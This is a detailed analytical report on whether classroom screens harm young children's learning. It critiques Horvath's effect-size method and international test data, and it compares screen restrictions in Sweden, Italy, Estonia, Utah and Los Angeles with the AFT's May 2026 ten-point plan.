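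The timing in Utah offers particularly little support for an argument about the early grades. Horvath dates the break there to 2015. The fourth graders who took NAEP that year had finished second grade in 2013, before the state's computer test began. The first fourth graders to spend kindergarten, first grade and second grade under the new testing system took NAEP in 2019. If devices caused the drop in 2015, they did so when those students were in third and fourth grade.

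Horvath concedes that none of this strictly proves causation. He argues more broadly that a correlation becomes convincing when it recurs across many states, countries and age groups, and when more exposure goes with worse results. He contrasts this with the correlation between swimming and eating ice cream, which is caused by hot weather and disappears outside summer. But that correlation also recurs in every country with a warm summer, and it gets stronger on hotter days. Repetition is useful only where the confounder is absent. Smartphones reached teenagers across the rich world in the same years as school laptops, and all fifty states went through the same pandemic, so their results aren't fifty independent tests. Better evidence would come from schools that bought laptops long before their pupils had smartphones, such as those in Maine in 2002.

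### How +0.29 becomes −0.13

The largest body of research in the testimony is a summary of 398 meta-analyses covering 21,155 studies of educational technology. Their average effect is positive, at 0.29 standard deviations, but Horvath reports it to the Senate as −0.13.

Horvath calculates his effect sizes by subtracting 0.42 from every result. The number comes from John Hattie, an education researcher whose *Visible Learning* books combine thousands of meta-analyses on many factors that might affect achievement. Horvath calls it the average impact of ordinary classroom instruction. He told Hess that nearly every method researchers try appears to help, so they compare each one with what pupils would have learned over time anyway. He explains the subtraction in a note in his testimony, but the table gives only the adjusted figures, under the heading "Effect Size."

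| Category | Meta-analyses | Reported effect | After subtracting 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All educational technology | 398 | 0.29 | −0.13 |
| Primary pupils | 27 | 0.39 | −0.03 |
| Secondary pupils | 10 | 0.31 | −0.11 |
| One-to-one laptops | 3 | 0.12 | −0.30 |
| Disadvantaged pupils | 4 | 0.16 | −0.26 |
| Online and distance learning | 42 | 0.20 | −0.22 |
| Intelligent tutoring systems | 5 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
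| Pupils with learning disorders | 9 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

*Source: Horvath's testimony, with the reported effects recovered by adding 0.42 back.*

The book's figures differ somewhat from these. Education Next quotes 0.16 for one-to-one laptops and 0.61 for pupils with learning disorders.

The subtraction removes the gain from ordinary teaching twice. In a hypothetical example, two classes start the year with an average of 500 points on a test with a standard deviation of 100. One class has ordinary lessons and ends the year at 542, a gain of 0.42 standard deviations. The other uses some software as part of its lessons and ends at 571. A controlled study compares the two final averages, so the effect of the software is (571 − 542) ÷ 100 = 0.29. That comparison already excludes the 42 points that children gain from ordinary teaching, because both classes gained them. Subtracting 0.42 from 0.29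 gives −0.13, which would mean that the software class finished at 529, behind the other class, when it actually finished 29 points ahead.

The subtraction would make sense if 0.29 were a before-and-after gain, with no comparison group. A software class that went from 500 to 529 while ordinary classes went from 500 to 542 would have fallen behind. But program evaluations normally compare two groups, as Kraft (2020) explains. Hattie's averages may mix the two kinds of result, according to a reader's comment on a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018). If so, subtracting the same number from every average would not correct them all.

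The English trial of onebillion's apps in Year 1 found an effect of 0.24. Horvath's method would subtract the 0.42 benchmark, giving −0.18, and rate the apps as worse than the lessons they outperformed in the trial. If the benchmark represents a normal year's learning, it is also a poor fit for young children, because second graders gain more than twice that much in reading.

Even after the subtraction, the table offers little support for taking devices out of the early grades. The adjusted figure for primary pupils is −0.03 with a standard error of 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. By Horvath's own method, educational technology does about as well as ordinary teaching in primary school, and better there than in secondary school.

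A benchmark is more defensible as a way to choose between methods, because a school with limited time and money should prefer those that help most rather than settle for any that beats no treatment. In his book, Horvath accepts that pupils can learn with educational technology but says they learn more from methods such as explicit instruction (0.64) and guided discussion (0.82). On this view, −0.13 would mean that technology helps less than the average factor researchers have studied, which is a much weaker claim than saying it does worse than ordinary teaching.

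Sparks, in *Edtech is worth fighting for (2 of 2)*, replies that teachers can use technology to give explicit instruction or prompt a discussion, so schools don't have to choose between technology and those methods. Sparks is building a digital writing tool, so he has an interest in defending edtech, but the point is fair. He also quotes Hattie, the source of the 0.42 benchmark, as writing that technology has made a difference and "that is what an effect of 0.3 to 0.5 signifies."

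### Tipton's objections and the burden of proof

Tipton, the Northwestern University statistician, considers herself a skeptic of educational technology, but she told Chalkbeat that Horvath's benchmark is wildly unrealistic. In studies designed to identify causes, researchers consider effects as small as 0.10 large, according to Education Week (2025). Almost nothing schools do would meet a benchmark of 0.42 beyond the effect of ordinary teaching.

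Tipton also objects that the average of 0.29 may not mean much. A good summary has to strictly exclude poor studies, and Horvath's is an overview of other overviews. "We are so far from the original data," she said, that nobody knows what the average describes. The average also covers decades of technology, much of it obsolete. She knows of no high-quality summary of research on educational technology as a whole, and thinks one would be hard to produce because schools use technology in so many ways.

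Horvath shares some of these worries about quality. In a February 2026 post he wrote that the effects reported in new meta-analyses had jumped from about 0.30 in 2018 to well over 1.00 in 2024, which he considers far too fast to be real. He traced every study in one meta-analysis from 2019 and one from 2024. The newer one relied mostly on journals that the main academic indexes don't list, and studies from weaker journals reported much larger effects. Two meta-analyses are a small sample, but a shift toward weaker journals could plausibly explain the jump.

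The weak studies behind the 0.29 average are a better reason to distrust it than its falling short of 0.42. They suggest the true average is lower, though not necessarily below zero. When Kim and Gilbert adjusted their average for young children's apps to account for unpublished studies, it shrank but stayed positive.

Horvath replies to his critics that the burden of proof should fall on the companies selling the products. He told Chalkbeat that researchers are "much closer to proving that it's harmful" than to proving that it helps. In another post, he argues that companies replace their software faster than anyone can study it, so lawmakers who wait for proof of harm from each product will always act too late. He also estimates that Utah spent about $500 million on educational technology between 2015 and 2025, and says that even flat scores would be a poor return.

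His best example is i-Ready, the program that the Fairbanks kindergartners used. The company reports more than 13 million users from kindergarten through eighth grade, about one in three American pupils in those grades. Horvath searched for two weeks and found no randomized trial of it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University had done two studies with the developer. In reading, they found no significant link between using i-Ready and test scores. Horvath calculates that in mathematics, users improved by 7.8 percent and non-users by 7.0 percent. He estimates that this difference cost more than $535,000, at roughly $70 for each of 7,646 pupils.

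This argument is the strongest part of Horvath's case, and it doesn't depend on the inflection years or the 0.42. A district that can't point to good evidence for a program has little reason to put five-year-olds on it every day. But the argument doesn't show that the program harms them. It also applies to one product at a time, so it counts against i-Ready but not against the better-tested apps.

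Horvath also says that researchers can't ethically run long trials that expose children to technology they suspect is harmful. That may be true of trials that give screens to children who have none, but researchers could still test the effect of taking screens away. A district could remove devices from a randomly chosen half of its first-grade classes for a year and compare the results with the other half, and no child would get more screen time than before.

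### Device use and scores in other countries

The international evidence in Horvath's case comes mainly from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), a test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Horvath reports that students who use computers for more than six hours a day score 66 points lower, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation, than students who don't use them. In his testimony, he calls the relationship "monotonic," meaning that scores fall with every step up in screen time.

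Six hours is almost all of a seven-hour school day, so the 66-point gap is between two unusual groups of teenagers. Sparks objects that Horvath also ignores what students used the devices for. In the OECD's analysis of the 2022 round, most of the negative correlations came from using devices at school for leisure. Students who used them for learning for one to five hours a day scored about 20 points higher in mathematics than those who didn't use them for learning.

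The OECD published the 2025 round in September 2026. Its *Student school life and beyond* again separates device use for learning from device use for leisure and takes family background into account. Students across OECD countries reported using devices at school for an average of 1.7 hours a day for learning and another 1.1 hours for leisure.

| Use at school | Pattern in science scores |
|---|---|
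| For learning | Higher with up to five hours a day than with none or with very heavy use |
| For leisure | Highest with up to one hour a day, then lower with each further increase |

The OECD's education director, Andreas Schleicher, gave reporters a lower figure, saying that performance starts to decline after three hours of classroom technology a day, according to K-12 Dive. Both statements can be true if scores start to fall after three hours but stay above those of non-users until five. Either way, the relationship is a curve rather than the steady fall Horvath describes.

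Horvath attributed this pattern in earlier rounds to PISA's move from paper to computers in 2015. He says students who rarely used computers then scored lower because the format was unfamiliar, which made moderate users look better than they were. Unfamiliarity may have mattered in 2015, but this explanation is less convincing for teenagers in 2025, who spend several hours a day on devices outside school. It also conflicts with his advice that one to three short practice sessions are enough to prepare for a digital test.

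None of this shows that three hours of screens help teenagers learn. The OECD suggests that students who never use devices for learning may attend schools that are short of equipment or poorly prepared to use it, and such schools may differ in other ways too. The answers also come from the students themselves, and the OECD's *PISA 2025 Insights and Interpretations* (2026) advises particular caution with questionnaire results from the United States.

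Comparisons between countries support Horvath even less, and they are no stronger as proof. Countries with more school computers per student tend to have higher science scores, with a correlation of 0.37 after accounting for national income. Within countries, the number of computers makes no difference on average. Changes over time also fit his argument poorly. Students reported spending slightly less time on devices at school in 2025 than in 2022, yet reading and mathematics scores fell sharply across the OECD. The harm could build up over many years, but if so, a single round's figures for daily use would be a poor guide to it.

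PISA's findings on distraction give Horvath more support. In the 2025 round, 28 percent of students said classmates were distracted by digital devices in most or all science lessons, and OECD (2026) reports that students in such classes did worse and felt less connected to their school. Distraction was more common where classes used devices more often. Students in schools that banned phones reported less distraction, but in most countries those schools had similar or lower science scores than schools without bans. This may be because schools with worse problems are more likely to adopt bans.

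Two other international studies include younger children. The Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS) tests fourth and eighth graders, and the Progress in International Reading Literacy Study (PIRLS) tests fourth graders. Education Next quotes Horvath's figures for the 2019 TIMSS, in which pupils who used computers daily scored 41 points lower in mathematics and 51 points lower in science than infrequent users. He gives no figure for PIRLS in his testimony, saying only that pupils with high classroom computer use have historically read less well. He also cites a 2023 paper by Salmerón and three colleagues, *Relation between digital tool practices in the language arts classroom and reading comprehension scores*, which he summarizes as finding that even modest daily use was associated with lower reading comprehension among US pupils.

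These results are closer to the early grades than any from PISA, and a 41-point gap would be serious if computers caused it. But the heaviest users may again be pupils who were already behind. Hendrick, who praises the book, notes that some of the international data combine very different uses of computers. A nine-year-old who spends half an hour on a phonics program could give the same answer about daily use as one who spends it on games. The youngest children in these studies are about nine, so none of the studies measured how using a tablet for 17 minutes a day affects a kindergartner.

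## Places that cut back on classroom screens before the speech

Weingarten said that several countries that pioneered educational technology were "reversing course after precipitous drops in student achievement," and named Sweden, Estonia and Italy. She also cited Los Angeles as a place that had already changed course. The four places made quite different changes, and only Los Angeles took school devices away from children in the early grades.

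### Sweden, Italy and Estonia

Swedish preschools take children from age one to five. From 2019 the national curriculum required them to let children use digital tools, often tablets. In 2023 the schools minister, Lotta Edholm, rejected the National Agency for Education's proposed digital strategy and announced that the government would drop the preschool requirement. She wanted to eventually end digital learning for children under six. Under the revised curriculum, which took effect in July 2025, preschools are supposed to be largely free of screens.

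Sweden's government also paid for printed books, spending 685 million kronor (about $60 million) in 2023 and 500 million a year for 2024 and 2025. The country has roughly 1.1 million pupils in compulsory school, so the 2023 funding came to about 620 kronor per pupil, enough for a textbook or two.

One reason for the change was advice from the Karolinska Institute, a medical university that commented on the draft strategy. It told the government that there was clear scientific evidence that digital tools impair learning, and recommended printed textbooks and teachers' expertise instead. That claim is too strong for young children, since apps for that age have a positive effect on average in trials.

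Sweden's other reason was a fall in reading scores. Its fourth graders averaged 555 points on PIRLS in 2016 and 544 in 2021, a drop of about 0.11 standard deviations that returned them to roughly their 2011 score of 542. Fifteen-year-olds' reading scores on PISA fell further, by 19 points between 2018 and 2022. Sweden kept its primary schools mostly open during the pandemic, so school closures are a weaker explanation there than in the United States.

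However, the preschool rule can't explain the fourth graders' scores. Children who took PIRLS in 2021 had left preschool in 2016, three years before digital tools became compulsory there. Some of them may have used tablets, since many preschools bought them before the rule. Any benefit of the reversal will also take years to appear in test scores, because a child who was five when the new curriculum took effect will not reach fourth grade until about 2030.

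Italy's main restriction is on phones. In July 2024 the education minister, Giuseppe Valditara, told schools to stop pupils from using smartphones from preschool through lower secondary school, even for lessons, and he extended the ban to high schools a year later. Teachers could still use tablets and computers with their classes. Valditara also encouraged schools to return to paper diaries for homework, and new curriculum guidelines, which schools began to introduce in 2026–27, give handwriting more weight. This emphasis fits the experiments in which children learned letters better with a pencil than with a keyboard. Weingarten's summary that Italy has returned to emphasizing handwriting, paper and traditional methods is therefore reasonable, but Italy is not a precedent for removing school devices from kindergartens.

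Estonia is the weakest of Weingarten's examples. She said that research there had linked more screen time for young children with weaker language skills, and that Estonians were "calling for more human-to-human interaction." She gave no reference, but the description matches *Weekend screen use of parents and children associates with child language skills*, published in 2024 by Jaan Tulviste and Tiia Tulviste of the University of Tartu. Parents of 421 children aged two and a half to four estimated each family member's screen time on a typical weekend day and filled in a questionnaire about the child's vocabulary and grammar. Children who used screens more had weaker language skills on average, and their parents tended to be heavy users too.

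The study measured screens at home, on days when preschools were closed, and nearly all the children were younger than American prekindergartners. It was also a survey at a single point in time, so it can't show whether screens crowded out conversation. Parents who talk less to their children may also hand them a tablet more often, or a child who speaks little may be easier to occupy with one. The finding is a reason to worry about toddlers' screen use on weekends, but it is very weak evidence about school devices.

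Estonia does not appear to have restricted classroom screens by national rule, and in the 2025–26 school year it began a program to give about 20,000 high school pupils access to AI chatbots for learning. Estonia led Europe in mathematics and science in the 2022 PISA tests. Its mathematics score had fallen 13 points since 2018, close to the average fall across the OECD.

### Utah and the meaning of "screen-time"

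American states began to legislate on school screens shortly before the speech. *In Pivot, Teachers Union Pitches 'Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On' Plan* (Jones and Beam, 2026) cites Vermont's Act 72 and Utah's S.B. 267 as laws that restrict them, but neither is a good precedent for the AFT's demand. Act 72, a 2025 education law, is mainly known for making schools keep pupils off their own phones during the school day, starting in 2026–27. That is different from limiting the laptops and tablets that schools hand out.

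*Software in Education Amendments* (S.B. 267, 2026) directs Utah's State Board of Education to study school software but sets no screen limits. Before the Utah Legislature narrowed the bill and passed it, it would have required the board to verify independently that the software works and to publish a list of approved products. The board must now publish guidance on good practice before July 1, 2027. The topics it must examine include "addictive" design features, such as points and badges that reward time spent on a product instead of learning. That could cover some of the games that kept the Fairbanks kindergartner collecting coins, but the bill doesn't forbid them.

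Utah's screen rule is in a companion bill, H.B. 273. Governor Spencer Cox endorsed both proposals in January 2026. According to KSL's *Utah, the state that wants to unplug America's schools*, officials cited studies linking digital distractions to lower academic performance. FastDemocracy's *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026) records that Cox signed H.B. 273 on March 18, more than two months before Weingarten's speech.

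The text of the Utah Legislature's *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026) tells the state board to write a model policy for schools. For kindergarten through third grade, the policy must:

- prohibit all "screen-time" in the classroom, except for introducing the state's computer science standards and for preparing for and taking state tests;
- prohibit any requirement that schools have one device per pupil;
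- stop pupils from taking school devices home; and
- prohibit homework that needs the internet or school technology.

The restrictions don't apply to technology in a disabled pupil's official support plan, to online schools, or to courses in which technology is integral to the subject.

The law defines "screen-time" unusually narrowly, as only the time a pupil spends on a device in class without "instruction, guidance, or interaction" from a teacher or other school staff. A first grader's 20 minutes alone with a phonics app would count, but using the same app with an aide's help probably wouldn't, and neither would watching a video that the teacher stops to discuss. The rule therefore mainly targets children working on their own, which is what most individual practice software was made for.

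This distinction has some merit, since the adult in charge seemed to matter in the English onebillion trial. However, the definition doesn't specify how much guidance is enough. A teacher who walks around a room of 25 children on tablets is interacting with some of them, and it is unclear whether the rest are having screen time. The definition also discourages the arrangement that teachers in Heubeck's account valued, in which some children use tablets while the teacher works with a small group.

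News reports often leave out the definition. Parshall writes in *The backlash against screens in schools is escalating* (*Scientific American*) that Utah's law bans screens in classrooms for kindergarten through third grade, except for computer science and testing. The state's parent-teacher association, Utah PTA, supported the bill and described it in terms closer to its text, writing in *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026) that it is "not a safety law or a ban."

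Staff at the Utah State Board of Education presented a draft of the *Utah Instructional Technology and Artificial Intelligence Model Policy and Implementation Resource* in August 2026. Under the draft, teachers of the youngest children may still, for example, use technology to demonstrate ideas in reading, mathematics and science, and bring in devices for activities they choose and direct. Schools can keep "centers," the tables small children rotate between, but the draft suggests partner work or print-based practice where the rule limits independent use of technology. It also says that the policy should support, "not delay," the development of technology skills, and that pupils should become familiar with the systems they will take tests on.

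In their memo, staff asked a committee of the Utah State Board of Education to approve the draft and send it to the full board. The law required the board to post a finished policy before December 1, 2026, but it is unclear whether the board has given final approval. Districts then have until July 1, 2027 to hold a public meeting and then adopt the policy or an amended version with a similar structure for each grade range. If a district does nothing, the state's model becomes its policy, and the board can withhold some technology grants from districts that don't comply.

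Utah's restriction for the youngest children is therefore law, but most of its effect is still to come. Since July 2026, districts have had a general duty to minimize "non-essential" screen time, but the rules for each grade will reach classrooms through local policies. How strict those policies are will depend partly on how far a district can amend the model policy and still have a "similar" structure.

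The bill appropriates no money, although the Utah State Board of Education's *Legislative Summary 2026* (2026) lists $127,900 for it in a separate budget bill. That might pay for writing and supervising the policy, but it would not buy workbooks for four grades. Sweden paid for books when it cut back on screens, but Utah has left that cost to its districts, which may save some money on software.

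In March 2026, Alabama and Utah became the first states to limit classroom screens, according to Parshall. Alabama's law requires the state's education department to set limits on screen time in early childhood education. Gecker reports that at least 14 states had proposed similar laws by late May.

### Los Angeles

The Los Angeles school district, which once planned to give every kindergartner an iPad, acted sooner than Utah's districts. Local parents and teachers founded Schools Beyond Screens in 2025. Gecker reports that parents in the group pressed the district at board meetings, on social media and in private talks with administrators. Much of their frustration was about older children. The eighth-grade daughter of one member, Katie Pace, watched YouTube on her school Chromebook during the 30-minute bus ride and had almost all her homework online.

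On April 21, 2026, the board voted 6–0 for a resolution by member Nick Melvoin to limit screens. The Educator's Room reported that board president Scott Schmerelson recused himself. *Nation's 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use* (Langreo and Prothero, 2026) explains that the resolution required administrators to write a policy for the 2026–27 school year that would end pupils' use of devices through first grade and set maximum times for each higher grade. The policy also had to stop pupils from choosing their own YouTube videos. K-12 Dive adds that the policy had to ban devices at lunch and recess in elementary and middle schools, and encourage laptop carts or computer labs instead of one device per child in grades two through five.

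Melvoin described the vote as a correction after the pandemic. He told Yu (2026) that the district had never "recalibrated or reset our relationship with technology" after sending every child home with a device. He also cited studies that link screen time with poor sleep, anxiety and depression, and estimated that few classrooms in the city used screens in ways that helped pupils learn. In LAUSD's *L.A. Unified Board Approves Board Member Nick Melvoin’s Resolution*, his colleague Tanya Ortiz Franklin said the youngest children need room for play and human contact to develop basic cognitive and social skills. That is a better argument for a rule in kindergarten than the studies of sleep and anxiety, which concern screen use in general, but there is little evidence on how much play or talk a classroom tablet displaces.

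The district then asked for public comments, and officials told LAist that nearly 19,000 people had responded since May, most often with concerns about pupils' focus and attention. On June 23 the board unanimously approved the policy after Melvoin persuaded it to lower the proposed limits for several grades. The LA Local lists the limits for second grade and up.

| Grades | Limit on district devices, homework included | Start |
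|---|---|---|
| Preschool to 1 | No use | August 2026 |
| 2–3 | 20 minutes a day or 100 a week | November 2026 |
| 4–5 | 30 minutes a day or 150 a week | November 2026 |
| 6–8 | 60 minutes a week per subject, 360 in all | January 2027 |
| 9–12 | 90 minutes a week per subject, 600 in all | January 2027 |

K-12 Dive reported a much looser limit of 60 minutes a day for grades two through five, which was probably the proposal before Melvoin's amendment. Good Morning America's *LA school district approves new screen time limits for students* (2026) confirms the 20-minute limit for second and third grade.

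The policy exempts district and state tests, and subjects such as computer science that depend on computers. A first grader in Los Angeles may therefore still take a test on a tablet, which the AFT's proposal would normally rule out. Pupils with disabilities who need devices can use them without limit. The policy covers devices that the district issues to pupils, and the YouTube rule covers only videos that pupils choose, so a kindergarten teacher can presumably still play a song on the classroom screen.

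The Los Angeles limit for second graders is tight but not drastic. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, median use in first and second grade was about 25 minutes a day, so a typical second grader there would lose about five minutes under the limit. But some of the better-tested programs would not fit. The English onebillion trial, for example, called for 120 minutes a week. In Los Angeles, most of the trial's six-year-olds would fall under the outright ban, and a second grader would exceed the weekly limit by 20 minutes from the program alone.

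### The first months of the Los Angeles policy

The ban for preschool through first grade began when school opened in August. Michigan Public's *The school year begins in LA with one big change* (2026), an NPR story, reports that software will record older pupils' weekly device use but won't shut a device off when a pupil reaches the time limit. The district will examine the data at the end of the year and adjust the rules. Digital textbooks don't count toward the limit, which may be a large exception in schools that have replaced their printed ones.

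Counting minutes is simple, but it treats all uses of a screen alike. Someone interviewed for OPB's *Several states — and the LA public schools — are setting limits* (2026) objected that "not all minutes are equal" and that passively watching videos is different from the interactive activities many teachers use. Utah's law is meant to separate good uses from bad ones by whether an adult is involved. Los Angeles avoids having to judge uses, but it counts a second grader's reading practice the same as a cartoon.

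Teachers complained of a rushed start. Armaghan Khan, a middle school science teacher, told NPR that about 75 percent of the work in his classes had been on screens, partly because he had a lab but no budget for it. His pupils used a car crash simulator to study Newton's laws. "I don't feel like I'm being set up for success," he said. Pia Sadaqatmal, the district's chief academic officer, asked teachers to treat 2026–27 as a transition year. A month later, LAist's *How LAUSD teachers are adapting to accommodate screen time policy* (2026) reported that teachers were struggling to change how they taught and managed their classes.

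These accounts come mostly from the grades where pupils used screens the most and where the limits had not yet started. They include little about kindergarten, where there may have been less screen use to replace. The limits for second through fifth grade were due to begin in November, but it is not clear whether they began on time or how they have gone.

The policy's cost is also unknown. The district must audit its technology contracts, which the teachers' union says are worth $1.6 billion, but that figure covers all grades and is not an estimate of savings. Board member Kelly Gonez said in April that the board still had to discuss its use of i-Ready. The tracking data also won't show whether the policy helps children learn, because they record only how long pupils use devices.

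Other California districts cited cost as a reason for cutting back. Gecker reports that Fresno's school district was spending $4 million a year to repair and replace laptops, and told its 40,000 elementary pupils to return the ones they had taken home, though they would still use computers in class. Simi Valley stopped sending devices home with younger pupils because of repair costs, video games and "inappropriate Google searches." Arlington, Virginia, went further and stopped issuing iPads to children before first grade.

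Such districts were a minority. In a 2026 Education Week survey that Parshall cites, 74 percent of teachers and school leaders said their schools had not cut spending on educational technology in response to parents' objections and had no plans to do so soon.

### Where each rule draws the line

The table compares the main precedents with the AFT's proposal.

| Place | Pupils under the strictest rule | What the rule restricts | Position in December 2026 |
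|---|---|---|---|
| AFT proposal | Prekindergarten to grade 2 | All screens, online tests included, unless there is a compelling reason | Proposal only |
| Sweden | Preschool, ages 1–5 | Curriculum expects little screen use | In force since July 2025 |
| Italy | Preschool through high school | Pupils' phones | In force |
| Estonia | None | No national limit on classroom screens | – |
| Vermont | All grades | Pupils' phones | Applies from 2026–27 |
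| Utah | Kindergarten to grade 3 | Device use without staff involvement | Districts must adopt policies before July 2027 |
| Los Angeles | Preschool to grade 1 | District-issued devices, except for tests and some other uses | In force since August 2026 |

None of these places set its cutoff at the end of second grade, as the AFT did. Los Angeles bans screens through first grade and allows second graders 20 minutes a day, while Utah's restrictions run through third grade but permit screens when an adult is involved. Neither has justified its cutoff with evidence that children above and below it respond differently to devices. The AFT's cutoff has a practical advantage because a ban through second grade would end just as required state tests begin, whereas Utah had to write an exception for the tests into its rule.

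No published study appears to have measured whether children learned, played or talked more after any of these changes. Los Angeles is the closest precedent for the AFT's proposal, but its youngest pupils had not yet been taught under the new policy when Weingarten cited it in May.

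## The speech of 27 May 2026

Weingarten spoke at the National Press Club in Washington, five weeks after the Los Angeles school board voted to limit screens. She talked mostly about artificial intelligence, school funding, private school vouchers and what she called active learning. Her demand for the youngest children was a single sentence, the first of ten points. She did not explain why it should apply through second grade rather than through kindergarten or fifth grade.

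### What the ten points demand

Point one calls for "No screens (including online assessments) for students in prekindergarten through second grade." Weingarten allowed an exception where "there is a compelling reason," and gave the example of a screen used "to most effectively support a student with special needs." The other nine points, in brief, are:

2. No student-facing AI in elementary schools, supervision by educators wherever older pupils use it, and no "social companion" chatbots, which simulate human relationships, until at least age 16.
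3. Active learning, such as projects and career training, as the norm in every grade, with a new system of school accountability to match.
4. A solid foundation in literacy, numeracy and civic engagement.
5. A focus on well-being, so that pupils and their families have their basic needs met.
6. Protection for intellectual property and academic freedom, and support for teachers in deciding how to use technology in their own classrooms.
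7. A "gold standard" of safety and privacy for AI in schools, with no school business for companies that can't meet it.
8. An independent research consortium that takes no money from the industries whose products it studies.
9. Adequate state and federal funding.
10. A "tech tax" on large technology companies, to pay for harm to families such as lost jobs.

Education Week reporter Sarah Sparks (2026) observed in *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* that the technology demands were part of a larger plan that also included traditional progressive proposals, such as more money for public schools.

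The exception in point one isn't limited to special needs, because the words "such as" make them one example of a compelling reason. A school might argue that a five-year-old who has just arrived from Guatemala needs a tablet to translate, or that a first grader who is behind in reading needs a phonics app. Weingarten didn't say who would decide what counts as compelling. Utah's law ties its exception to a disabled pupil's official support plan, which is easier to apply but leaves out children who don't have a plan yet.

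She also didn't define a screen. "No screens for students" could cover only the devices that children hold, or every screen they look at. The mention of online assessments suggests that she mainly meant the devices children hold. If so, a kindergarten teacher could still show a picture book on the classroom display or play a song from YouTube. Sarah Sparks described the demand more broadly, as a ban on all screen use under grade 3. The difference matters because the classroom display could account for more of a young child's screen time than the school tablet.

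For grades three to five, the plan has a rule on AI but no limit on screen time. A child could go from no screens in the last week of second grade to unlimited laptop use in the first week of third. Los Angeles avoids this jump because its limits rise gradually from grade to grade.

Weingarten also did not name a law, an agency or a deadline. She acknowledged that public education is a state and local responsibility, so her demand would have to become a state law, a school board policy or a clause in a union contract. The union has the most direct influence over contracts. Weingarten said AI would come up in "virtually every contract negotiation" that year, and the AFT's affiliate in St. Paul, Minnesota, had recently won contract language on it. But a contract binds only one district, and a ban on screens in the early grades would have to compete with demands on pay and class sizes.

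Point six fits awkwardly with point one. If teachers should make "classroom-based decisions about technology integration," a kindergarten teacher who finds a letter-sounds app useful might expect to decide whether to use it. The union's press release partly resolves this by adding to Weingarten's sixth point that teachers would decide within state and local policies.

None of the points is devoted to parents, although Weingarten said in the speech that they "must have a real say." Jones and Beam, who study family technology policy at Georgetown University, criticize the omission, noting that some parents are trying to opt their children out of educational technology and that others have sued the companies behind i-Ready and IXL, another practice program, for using children's data without parental consent.

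### The "huge experiment"

After listing places that were cutting back on screens, Weingarten delivered the speech's most quoted line, "Intentional or not, all this tech has been a huge experiment on kids," and added that "experiments can go wrong." By "all this tech" she meant phones, social media and AI as well as school laptops. She then said that teachers, parents and districts could not manage the technology on their own, and accused the Trump administration of leaving it unregulated while technology companies funded the president's projects. In context, the line was mainly a complaint that nobody was protecting children. On the union's campaign page, Weingarten says "Our kids are not lab rats," a blunter version of the line.

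The comparison with an experiment is wrong if taken literally, because the spread of school devices had no comparison group and no measured outcome. Schools gave devices to nearly everyone within a few years, so hardly anyone was left to compare with. Almost no district recorded how long each child used a device, and the required state tests don't begin until third grade. A real experiment on this scale would also have put some children at risk, but researchers would know the result by now.

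The phrase is fairer in everyday language, because schools gave young children something new without knowing how it would turn out. The trials of learning apps provide some evidence about single programs, but not about a whole school day with devices.

The same criticism applies to taking the devices away. If every school removed them from the early grades in the same year, there would again be no comparison group, and nobody could tell what effect the change had. Removing them is less risky than introducing them was, because schools taught five-year-olds without tablets for generations. But a school that now relies on digital lessons and online tests can't simply return to how it worked in 2010.

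Point eight addresses this problem. Weingarten said it makes no sense for 50 states or 13,000 school districts each to investigate the best way to teach reading, or "how much and what type of screen time is appropriate" at different ages. She wanted the effects of screens, technology and AI at the top of the consortium's list. The proposal is sensible, but it implies that the question is still open, while point one already answers it for children up to about eight.

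She could defend acting before the evidence is in as a precaution. That makes sense if waiting might do serious harm and acting has little downside. For the early grades, however, the possible harm is poorly measured, and the downside depends on whether schools replace tablets with something better.

It is also unclear who would pay for the research. According to Weingarten, the administration had refused to distribute $289 million that Congress had appropriated for education research. Jones and Beam ask who is left to fund independent studies when neither federal money nor technology companies' money is available. Weingarten suggested creating a new body with pooled public and philanthropic funds, or returning to the original idea of the federal Institute of Education Sciences, which would give contracts to outside researchers. The tech tax could in principle help, because companies that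 pay a tax don't choose the studies it funds, as a sponsor might. But Weingarten proposed the tax to compensate families for the effects of technology and did not set any of it aside for research.

Weingarten wanted to avoid sounding hostile to technology in general. "I'm not calling for an AI ban or a Chromebook bonfire," she said, and described her aim as balancing the benefits and the harms. That accurately describes her plan for older pupils, who would keep their laptops and could use AI under supervision. But for the early grades, point one comes close to a blackout, depending on how broadly schools read "screens" and "compelling reason," although Jones and Beam write that she "did not propose a technological blackout for young students."

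### From the AI academy to the screen ban

Less than a year before the speech, the union had partnered with some of the companies it now wanted to tax. In summer 2025, it set up the National Academy for AI Instruction, a five-year, $23 million program that trains teachers to use AI, with funding from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. At the time, Sarah Sparks recalls, the union wanted a "seat at the table" with the companies developing AI for schools.

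The other influence on Weingarten that same summer was a conversation with Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist and the author of the bestseller *The Anxious Generation*. In her union column *Devices-down, eyes-up, hands-on learning*, Weingarten (2026) traces her alarm to that conversation, which she calls her "OMG moment." Haidt was the guest at a session of the union's book club, which the Albert Shanker Institute (2025), a research organization that Weingarten also heads, lists for August 24, 2025. Afterwards she read research, talked to parents and teachers, and looked at her own grandchildren's experiences, which led to the ten-point plan.

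Haidt spoke that day about phones and play. According to AFT's *Fighting the addiction*, he described a "tragedy in two acts." First, from the 1990s, parents stopped letting children play outdoors unsupervised because it seemed too dangerous. Then smartphones arrived, and nearly everyone had one by 2015. He proposed four rules: no smartphone before age 14, no social media before 16, no phones in school from the first bell to the last, and more independence and free play. None of these rules covers the tablets and laptops that schools hand out, so Weingarten must have extended the argument to kindergarten classrooms later, drawing on other sources.

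Jones and Beam call the speech a pivot, and the tone has obviously changed. The substance is less contradictory, because the academy teaches adults, and a union can reasonably want teachers to understand AI while wanting to keep it away from seven-year-olds. Weingarten says the academy's most popular class is about critical thinking and "cognitive offloading," or letting a chatbot do the thinking. She says its purpose is for teachers to master AI "so it doesn't master them."

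The companies' funding of the academy is harder to defend. Under point eight, researchers may not take money from companies whose products they study, because a sponsor might influence the findings. A company that pays to train teachers has a similar interest in what they learn. Weingarten answers that the companies have "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum and that educators design and run the academy. She is in a position to know, but she also has reason to defend a deal she made.

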